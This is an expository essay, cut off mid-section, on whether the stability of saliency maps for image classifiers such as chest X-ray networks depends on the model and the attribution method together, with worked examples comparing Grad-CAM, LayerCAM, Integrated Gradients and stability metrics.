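# Whether the stability of AI explanations depends on the model and the attribution method together

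## What attribution maps are and what "stable" can mean

A neural network that classifies images outputs a score for each possible label but no explanation of those scores. Attribution methods are algorithms that try to provide some of that explanation by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. The heatmap a method produces for one image is called an attribution map, or a "saliency map" in many papers. Developers of medical AI lay these maps over scans so doctors can check whether the model relied on the diseased tissue or on something irrelevant, and they often report that the maps are "stable".

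A model correctly labels a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia, and an attribution map highlights the hazy patches in both lungs. After further training, the model's accuracy is the same, but the map for the same X-ray highlights a different area. The training changed the model's weights, but the map alone can't show whether the model now relies on different evidence for the diagnosis or only the picture of its reasoning changed. This case comes from Elangovan and Ting (2026), who argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that a stability claim means little unless it names the attribution method.

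### From an image to a heatmap

Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks. These pass an image through a stack of layers, and each layer slides small learned filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in late layers to larger structures such as parts of objects. The network then turns the last feature maps into one score per class. Below, $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$.

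The other ingredient is the gradient: the rate at which the score changes when one number in the network changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. The simplest attribution map, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, takes the gradient at every pixel and keeps the largest magnitude across the colour channels $q$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_q \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ijq}} \right|$$

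A bright spot in this map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. This sensitivity can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output's value is entirely due to $x$.

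Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence (for images, usually a black one). It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so $x$ gets $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, as it should. In general the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. However, they also depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a black beetle. Under a black baseline, the bright background gets attribution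 but the centre of the beetle gets none. Air-filled lung is also dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline tends to give too little attribution to the region that a chest classifier should use.

Grad-CAM, the method behind the heatmap in the opening case, stops at a late convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradients over all $Z$ positions of a feature map to get a single weight for that map, then add up the weighted feature maps:

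$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. The software then stretches the result to the size of the image. It may have to stretch it a lot, because late layers are coarse. Each cell can cover a patch about 32 pixels wide, according to *F-CAM*, a paper on higher-resolution maps. At that scale, the grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image is only seven by seven cells.

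Averaging over the whole feature map favours patterns that take up a lot of room. In an illustration by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, three feature maps respond on 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the small ones fade from the final heatmap. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. The second formula is the simplified one that Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, derive from the code in common use:

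$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \big(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\big)\, \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second term in the denominator is usually small next to 2. Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 photographs through one network and found that the $\alpha$ values clustered around one half. If these values are all about equal, the weighting has almost no effect, and Grad-CAM++ is in practice Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

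Both methods still give each feature map one weight. LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed to bring out finer detail, gives every position its own. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) writes it out as:

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

For example, a feature map might have two cells, both with the value 4, and gradients of $+1$ and $-0.5$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and gives both cells a score of 1. LayerCAM gives the first cell 4 and the second 0. Grad-CAM therefore highlights a cell where more activity would lower the class score, a side effect of averaging that *MetaCAM* (2023) also points out. Grad-CAM++ also highlights both cells equally, because it applies one weight to the whole map.

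Three more methods come up often. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which greys out random sets of patches in the image, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the patch scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values from game theory by switching features on from a baseline one at a time and averaging each feature's effect over the possible orders. XRAI cuts the image into overlapping segments and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients attribution per unit of area.

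These methods can disagree even when none of them is in error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley averaging gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

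An attribution method's name doesn't fully specify the calculation. Lerma and Lucas found software called "Grad-CAM" that drops negative gradients, and other software that takes gradients of the final probabilities instead of the raw scores used in the original paper. The choice of layer also matters. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, applied Grad-CAM to the same network at five depths, and the overlap between the maps and the true object outlines went from 10% at the shallowest to 25% at the deepest. A method gives a single map for a given model and image only when every such setting is fixed (layer, target class, baseline, normalisation, threshold, software version). A method with all these settings fixed is called an *attribution operator*.

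### Stable against what?

Stability means that the map changes little when something else changes, and papers differ on what that something is.

| What the tester varies | What stays fixed | Where a change in the map can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and operator | The model treats the two images differently, or the method magnifies a trivial difference |
| The random seed of training | Architecture, data and method | The two copies learned different evidence, or the method picks up differences that don't affect the prediction |
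| The architecture | Data and method | As above, and also a different layer and grid size |
| The training stage | Architecture and operator | New evidence, or a new internal arrangement of the old evidence |
| The method's settings or sampling | Model and input | The method only |

Similarity between two trained copies of one architecture is called *repeatability*, and similarity between two architectures is called *reproducibility*. The opening case belongs in the fourth row. A good score in one row does not guarantee a good score in another.

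Only the last row isolates the method. LIME belongs in that row because its patches are random. Ribeiro and colleagues expected their weighting of the samples to keep the noise small, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not ignore. Integrated Gradients is not itself random, but some users average over several random baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the map then changes with every run.

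The middle rows are harder to interpret, because a map can move while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose further training makes one layer of a network shift every feature map one cell to the left and the next layer shift everything back. The network still gives every image the same scores, ignoring effects at the image edges. Grad-CAM at the shifted layer now draws its heatmap one cell to the left, which can mean 32 pixels. The Integrated Gradients map doesn't move, because it depends only on the function from pixels to score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it. Real fine-tuning is messier than this example and usually changes the function too.

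Integrated Gradients has a different weakness, which Kapishnikov and colleagues showed with two-pixel toy models. At the input being explained, changing either pixel makes the score collapse, so both matter equally. For some of these models, Integrated Gradients still gave one pixel an attribution of zero, because its path from the baseline crosses distant regions where the models differ at random. The researchers add that different starting weights or learning rates can cause such differences in practice. Two training runs could therefore produce models that give the same scores for an X-ray and all images close to it, but get different maps.

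### Measuring how far a map moved

For small changes to the input, most measures look for the worst case. Write $E(x)$ for the map of input $x$ and $\delta$ for a small perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$. The local Lipschitz measure, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2018, is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input. Max-sensitivity drops the division:

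$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sup_{0<\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad \text{MaxSens}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|$$

Low values on both measures mean a stable map, but the two can give very different impressions. For example, the plain gradient of the earlier function drops from 1 to 0 at $x=1$. At $x=0.99$, a nudge of just over 0.01 changes the attribution by 1. Max-sensitivity is 1, while the Lipschitz ratio is close to 100 and grows without limit as $x$ gets nearer to the kink. Both measures also depend on units. Multiplying every value in the map by ten raises both scores tenfold, so comparing raw scores across methods tells a reader very little.

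Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, address the units by using percentage changes. They have a deeper objection too. Two inputs can look alike and get the same label while the network processes them quite differently inside, and then a good map *ought* to change. Their relative stability measures all have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|_p}{\max(D, \epsilon_{\min})}$$

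where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. For relative input stability, $D$ is the percentage change in the input. For relative representation stability it is the percentage change in the network's internal values, and for relative output stability the change in its raw scores. High values again mean instability. With the second version, a map that moves because the model's internal processing moved gets a milder score than one that moves for no reason, which is close to what the X-ray case calls for. One drawback is that the numerator divides by the map itself, and Grad-CAM maps contain many exact zeros. Agarwal and colleagues tested on tables of credit, bail and income data, where this is less of a problem than it would be with images.

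The condition that the predicted class stays the same matters because a map for a different prediction can be expected to look different. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026), a benchmark with rotations, brightness changes and image compression, reports that without this filter up to 99% of its image pairs involved a changed prediction.

When the tester varies the seed, the architecture or the training stage, there is no $\delta$ to divide by, and papers simply score how alike two maps are. The most common score in this debate is intersection over union (IoU). The tester rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the cells above a threshold, and divides the number of cells that both maps keep by the number that at least one keeps. Here are two maps with six cells each:

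| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

At the threshold of 0.2 that Elangovan and Ting use, the first map keeps cells 1, 2 and 3 and the second keeps cells 2, 3 and 4. They share two of these four cells, so the IoU is 0.5. With the same maps and a threshold of 0.6, the first keeps cells 1 and 2, the second keeps only cell 3, and the IoU is 0.

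Spearman's rank correlation needs no threshold. It ranks the cells of each map from least to most important and correlates the ranks, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. For these two maps it is 0.19. Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, is about −0.01. So a developer could accurately describe this pair as either half overlapping or unrelated.

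The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$ inside it:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1}{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{12} + c_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by values near zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. But wherever both maps are blank, all the means and variances are zero, so the formula also gives 1. Two maps with small highlights in different places can therefore score well because both are blank elsewhere.

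IoU has the opposite bias, towards large highlights. If two maps each highlight a share $p$ of the image, in unrelated places, their expected IoU is about $p/(2-p)$. That is 0.05 when each covers a tenth of the image, 0.33 at a half and 0.67 at four fifths. Beyond a half, the two regions have to overlap. At four fifths, the IoU can't fall below 0.6. Coarse highlights also raise IoU. When a highlighted square moves sideways by 16 pixels, the IoU with its old position is 0.33 if the square is 32 pixels wide, but 0.78 if it is 128 pixels wide. Methods that read a seven-by-seven grid produce wide blobs, and a low threshold widens them further. An IoU of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret unless the highlighted area is also reported. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar avoid the problem by comparing only the 100 highest values in each map, out of about 150,000, which leaves almost no overlap by chance.

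### Stable, faithful, plausible

None of these scores measures whether a map is right, which can mean two things. A map is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used, and *plausible* if it matches what a human expert would mark. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". No expert would pick those words, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was implausible because it was faithful to a bad model, and a more plausible one would have hidden the model's fault.

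Stability is separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. An "attribution method" for chest X-rays could ignore the model and paint the same two lung-shaped ovals on every image. Its maps would contain no information about the model, but its Lipschitz and max-sensitivity scores would be zero, the best possible. Its IoU, SSIM and rank correlation would all be 1 under a new seed, a new architecture or any amount of further training. Radiologists might even find the maps fairly plausible, since the ovals cover the area where lung disease appears.

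A faithful map can also score as unstable. If a little noise makes a model switch its evidence from one lung to the other, a faithful map has to change too, and every measure above will rate it as less stable. Even a harmless shift of the whole image by 20 pixels should shift the map by 20 pixels, which looks like instability unless the tester moves the map back before comparing.

Some published methods come close to the painted ovals. Kapishnikov and colleagues cite tests in which certain methods gave similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Elangovan and Ting mention Guided Backpropagation, which behaved like an edge detector in the same line of tests. An edge detector traces the ribs and the heart border in much the same way before and after fine-tuning, so its map would not have moved in the opening case, however much the model's reasoning had changed.

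## The case that stability belongs to the model and method together

Unlike an edge detector, most attribution methods respond to the model, but each one detects some kinds of change and misses others. Elangovan and Ting base their argument on this.

Testing with one method can't show whether the X-ray map in the opening case moved because of the model or the method. A developer who tests a model with LayerCAM alone learns how its LayerCAM maps behave, but not how its Grad-CAM++ maps would. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability arises from the model and method together, and that a model has no stability of its own. They base this on an experiment in which three chest X-ray networks of similar accuracy changed places in the stability ranking when the method changed.

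### A weak claim and a strong one

The position paper makes two claims, one weak and one strong. The weak claim is that anyone who reports stability should name the attribution method and limit the conclusion to it. The strong claim is that nobody should call a model's explanations stable *in general* without cross-method validation, which means repeating the test with methods that compute importance differently. In their conclusion, Elangovan and Ting let researchers choose between validating across methods and limiting their claims to the method they tested.

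Elangovan and Ting word their call for cross-method validation more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract on the ICML website, they call for "mandatory cross-method validation in XAI research" (XAI is short for explainable AI). In the full paper's abstract, they say only that explanation-based claims "should be validated across multiple attribution methods". Their first recommendation in the paper still has "Mandatory" in its heading, and in it they ask journals and conferences to require results from at least two methods. But a paper that used one method and admitted the limit would also satisfy the question they draft for reviewers.

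Neither claim requires different methods' maps to match. A LayerCAM map could highlight the left lung before and after fine-tuning, while a Grad-CAM++ map highlighted the right lung both times. The model would still pass because each method's map stayed in the same place.

The weak claim is close to true by definition. For example, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) defines a robustness score that depends on the data point, its neighbourhood, the explanation method and the model, so the score cannot be computed without choosing a method. If anything, the weak claim requires too little detail. *SAM* (2020) found many methods highly sensitive to ordinary settings, such as the number of noisy copies of an image that SmoothGrad averages over, so a developer would have to name the method's settings as well as the method.

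A harder problem for the strong claim is which methods "general" covers. The painted lung-shaped ovals are perfectly stable for every model. A method that returned random noise would be unstable for every model, so no model is stable under every conceivable method. A general claim therefore only makes sense for a stated list of methods. Testing two methods from that list can refute the claim, but can't establish it unless the list contains only those two.

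Elangovan and Ting consider the objection that different methods measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. They partly accept it, and reply that one method therefore can't support a general claim. This reply applies to a developer who has made such a claim, but it gives a developer who claimed only LayerCAM stability no reason to run Grad-CAM++ as well. And if the methods do measure different things, good results on both are two separate facts about the model.

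### How the same change can look stable or unstable

A four-position network is enough to show the mechanism. The IoU scores below use the same scaling and 0.2 threshold as before.

Suppose the network has one feature map with activations (4, 2, 1, 1), and training changes the gradient from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 2). Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions and gets 0.5 both times, so its map doesn't change. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its position, so its highlight moves from the first position to the last.

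Suppose a different network has two feature maps. The first is active only at the first position, with activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and the second only at the last, with (0, 0, 0, 4). Training changes the first map's gradients from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 4, 4, 4), while the second map's stay at (0, 0, 0, 2). The network would now react strongly if the first map's pattern appeared in the other three positions, where it is absent in this image. LayerCAM multiplies the new gradients by activations of zero, so they have no effect. Grad-CAM averages them in, which raises the first map's weight from 0.5 to 3.5 and the first position's value from 2 to 14. The last position's value is still 2, which is now a seventh of the maximum and below the threshold.

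| Change in the network | Method | Map before | Map after | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient moves | Grad-CAM | (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Gradient moves | LayerCAM | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Gradient grows at inactive positions | Grad-CAM | (2, 0, 0, 2) | (14, 0, 0, 2) | 0.5 |
| Gradient grows at inactive positions | LayerCAM | (8, 0, 0, 8) | (8, 0, 0, 8) | 1 |

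The first network appears more stable with Grad-CAM, and the second appears more stable with LayerCAM. Neither ranking is wrong. Which method gives more stable maps depends on how the network changed, which a developer usually doesn't know in advance.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that most CAM methods differ in how they compute the average but still assign each feature map a single number. When there is only one feature map, any positive weight gives the same scaled heatmap, so all of these methods would miss the moving gradient. A developer who checked a Grad-CAM result with Grad-CAM++ could therefore miss it again. Elangovan and Ting allow for this by asking for methods with different mathematical foundations.

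The example does not apply to every layer of every network. Many image classifiers average each feature map over all positions just before the final classification. Selvaraju and colleagues worked through this case for a network with one linear layer after the averaging. The score depends on each feature map only through its average, so the gradient is the same at every position, and neither change in the table can happen at that layer. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ then give almost identical scaled maps, provided the $\alpha$ values in Grad-CAM++ are all close to one half, as they usually are. The two methods can differ in this way only at earlier layers, or in networks that don't average first.

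### What "depends on the pair" has to mean

Every stability score depends on the pair in the trivial sense that computing it takes a model and a method. The claim has more content if the score can't be split into a part for the model and a part for the method. Write $S_{ma}$ for the stability of model $m$ under method $a$. Any table of such scores can be broken down as

$$S_{ma} = \mu + r_m + c_a + \gamma_{ma}$$

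where $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $r_m$ is how far model $m$'s average lies above or below it, $c_a$ is the same for method $a$, and $\gamma_{ma}$ is the remainder, called the interaction. The gap between models A and B under method $a$ is then

$$S_{Aa} - S_{Ba} = (r_A - r_B) + (\gamma_{Aa} - \gamma_{Ba})$$

The method effect $c_a$ cancels. Without interaction between model and method, the gap between two models is the same under every method, so their ranking cannot reverse. A method can make every model look unstable without changing their order.

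However, interaction doesn't have to produce a reversal, as these invented scores show:

| Pattern | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 | Model effect | Method effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | ±0.10 | ±0.15 | 0 |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | ±0.15 | ±0.20 | ±0.10 |
| Reversed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | ±0.05 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |

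The interaction is equally large in the uneven and the reversed pattern. With two models and two methods, the order of the models flips between methods exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect. In the four-position example, the interaction is 0.375 and the model effect is 0.125, so the order flips.

A reversal is also stronger evidence of an interaction than an uneven gap. Compressing the low end of the scale and stretching the high end could make uneven gaps equal and remove the interaction, but it can't undo a reversal because it keeps the scores in the same order. To count as real, a reversal must still be larger than the noise. If the tester trains each architecture only once, $\gamma_{ma}$ includes random variation from that training run as well as any interaction. Separating them takes several trained copies of each architecture.

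Elangovan and Ting propose a different measure for benchmarks, computing the variance of one model's scores across methods and penalizing models for which it is high. This variance combines the method effect with the interaction. In the parallel pattern, both models get a variance of 0.0225, although there is no interaction. In the reversed pattern, model B's interaction is as large as model A's, but it cancels the method effect, so model B gets a variance of zero, the best possible value. Subtracting each method's average before computing the variance would fix this.

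The idea of judging a model and a method as one unit predates the position paper. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a chest X-ray network in two ways, one to move its Grad-CAM maps into the areas that radiologists had outlined and the other to move them out. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the network's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.84 before fine-tuning, 0.84 after the first method and 0.83 after the second. The maps hit the outlined area 11% of the time before fine-tuning, 58% after the first method and 3% after the second. So a poor match with the radiologists, which other researchers had blamed on Grad-CAM, could equally come from the network.

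Baniecki and colleagues then combined three networks with four methods and measured how far this kind of training could move each pair's maps. Their score is the share of attribution inside the outlines after the pull minus the share after the push, so a low score means that the maps were hard to move. To summarise the results they fitted a regression with a term for each network and a term for each method, but none for the interaction. It puts Swin, a vision transformer (a network that uses attention instead of mainly convolutions), 0.058 above the convolutional DenseNet whatever the method. The individual scores of the networks without pre-training don't fit that summary well:

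| Method | DenseNet | ViT (another transformer) | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.157 |

DenseNet's maps are the easiest to change under the plain gradient and the hardest under Integrated Gradients, and the ranking of all the networks reverses between the two methods. We would expect this if stability depends on the model and method together, though Baniecki and colleagues didn't set out to test that. I think this evidence is suggestive at most, because they trained each network from a single random seed. The full reversal also disappears after pre-training on radiology images, when DenseNet has the lowest score under both methods and only the two transformers still swap places.

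Larger comparisons support the same conclusion. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had limited robustness to small input changes on transformers with global attention. Attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention weights through its layers, gave stable maps that located objects poorly. It runs on only one of the eight networks, so its effect can't be separated from that network's.

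### What the no-free-lunch theorem covers

Elangovan and Ting also appeal to theory. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods, among them LIME, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, all do a version of the same thing. Each replaces the complicated model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, whose weights are the attributions:

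$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models, $\ell$ measures the error of $g$, and the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of altered inputs on which $g$ should match $f$. The methods differ in their neighbourhoods and error measures. For its neighbourhood, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients uses the faded versions between the baseline and the image, and LIME uses copies with some patches switched off.

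The theorem uses the distance $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst-case error of the best simple model over all inputs. For any explanation $g^*$ that is accurate throughout one neighbourhood of $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood of $x_0$ in which its error reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where $g^*$ does worst. The error at that input can't be smaller than the worst error of the best simple model.

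For example, let $f(x) = |x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and explain it at $x_0 = 0.5$. The line $g(x) = x$ matches the model exactly for all positive inputs, but at −1 it gives −1 where the model gives 1, an error of 2. The best single line for the whole range is flat at 0.5 and never errs by more than 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees a neighbourhood where the error of $g$ reaches at least 0.5, such as the interval from −1 to 0.5.

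The theorem needs few assumptions: the error measure must be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ match, and the "neighbourhood" can be as large as the whole input space. If $f$ is one of the simple models, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint.

This result does not explain why LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ rank the networks differently, although Elangovan and Ting write that it does. Han and colleagues explicitly exclude Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ from their framework, and LayerCAM isn't among their eight methods. The theorem is also about faithfulness for one fixed model, whereas stability compares maps before and after something changes. If fine-tuning left the function $f$ unchanged, the plain-gradient and Integrated Gradients maps would both stay the same, even though the theorem applies fully to both methods.

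The framework does give a reason to expect interaction among the methods it covers. If fine-tuning changes the model only on very dark images, the Integrated Gradients map can change, because its path starts from black, while the plain gradient at the real image stays the same. Han and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested explanations of a network that predicts life expectancy. LIME and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. They advise choosing the neighbourhood that suits the purpose and then using the method that fits that neighbourhood. This supports the weak claim much more than the strong one.

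Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, come closer to a theory of model-method pairs. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. For tabular data, they prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradients and curvature are known to be small. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on the method and the kind of model together. This result, too, is about information rather than stability, but it implies that identical gradient maps before and after fine-tuning do not limit how differently the two models can behave on other inputs, unless the models' complexity is limited.

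### The analogy with statistical significance

Elangovan and Ting compare claiming stability without naming a method to claiming statistical significance without naming a test. The analogy is good insofar as significance depends on the test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher defines "extreme" by choosing a test statistic, such as the difference between two averages, and the same data can be significant at the 5% level with one statistic but not with another.

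But it only supports the weak claim. Statisticians expect researchers to name their test, ideally before they see the data, but don't generally demand a second test to confirm the first. They worry about p-hacking, where someone runs several tests and reports the best result. Elangovan and Ting similarly worry that developers will publish a good LayerCAM score and leave out a worse Grad-CAM++ score. Committing to one method in advance would guard against that too.

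A stability score, such as an IoU of 0.7, also comes with no error rate, whereas a valid significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) partly addresses this. Its procedure samples many maps for an input, computes a confidence interval for each feature's attribution, and averages only the values inside the interval. With enough samples, the result converges to the median of the sampled maps. The procedure handles sampling noise within one method, but not variation from retraining the model or changing the method.

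Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) suggest a better comparison in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They define a statistic of a function as anything that takes a function, a data distribution and an input and returns a short list of numbers. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM all fit this definition, just as the mean and the median are statistics of a distribution. Suppose five households earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand. If the richest household's income rises to 600 thousand, the median stays at 40 and the mean rises from 40 to 148. If the incomes instead become 20, 30, 50, 50 and 50, the mean stays at 40 and the median rises to 50. As in the four-position example, it makes more sense to ask which statistic moved than whether the incomes were "stable in general".

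People know what a mean and a median measure, but Bordt and colleagues argue that many attribution methods have no such interpretation, so naming the method doesn't tell readers what its results mean. The methods are all meant to formalise which features matter for a prediction, but their results differ greatly, so they can't all be formalising the same idea. By contrast, several mathematicians defined computability in quite different ways, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a strong argument that they had captured the informal idea. By this standard, a radiologist can't tell what "the LayerCAM maps changed little" implies about the model, even though the statement is precise.

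Cross-method validation provides much weaker convergence than we have for the definitions of computability. Those definitions have been proved equivalent, whereas similar stability scores from two methods on a few networks are only an observation, which results from the next network could overturn.

There is still a practical reason to go beyond the weak claim. Bordt and colleagues point out that people often misread p-values, for instance as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, even though the correct reading is well known. Readers may similarly take "stable under LayerCAM" to mean "stable". Printing a second score from a different kind of method next to the first would make that mistake harder to make.

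## The case that the model, or the method, accounts for most of it

Every stability score comes from both a model and a method. One view is that the model accounts for most of the result, in which case a developer can rank models with any reasonable method, and a second method adds little. The rival view is that the method accounts for most of it, so developers should concentrate on choosing a good one, and the choice of model hardly matters.

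### Smooth models have steady gradients

The argument for the model starts from geometry. The plain gradient map shows the slope of the model's output $f$ at the image $x$. If $f$ bends slowly, its slope can't change much over a short distance. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes in each direction. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ adds up these changes along the way:

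$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt$$

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max_{0\le t\le 1}\|H(x+t\delta)\|\;\|\delta\|$$

Here $\|H\|$ is the curvature of $f$ in the direction where it bends most, so the gradient changes by at most this curvature times the size of the input change. Dividing by $\|\delta\|$ gives the ratio in the local Lipschitz measure, and for very small perturbations the largest ratio equals the curvature at $x$. The stability of the plain gradient under tiny input changes therefore depends only on the shape of the model's function.

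A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how quickly its gradient changes. Take $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, so they would make almost identical predictions. But the gradient of $f$ is always 1, while that of $g$ falls from 2 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.031. To get stable gradient maps, a developer would have to train a smoother model than $g$, because changing the maps' threshold or colour scale would leave the gradients as they are.

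The bound applies only to smooth functions. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero inside each piece and their gradient jumps where the pieces meet. The stability of their explanations depends on how many of these boundaries lie near the image and how large the jumps are.

The argument also applies most directly to the plain gradient. With a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients attribution for $g$ is $g(x) - g(0)$, which stays within 0.01 of $x$. The ripples that ruin the gradient map barely affect it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive bounds for both methods on a one-layer model $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$:

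$$\|\Delta_{\text{gradient}}\| \le c\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

$$\|\Delta_{\text{IG}}\| \le \Big(m\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\,\|x'-x\|$$

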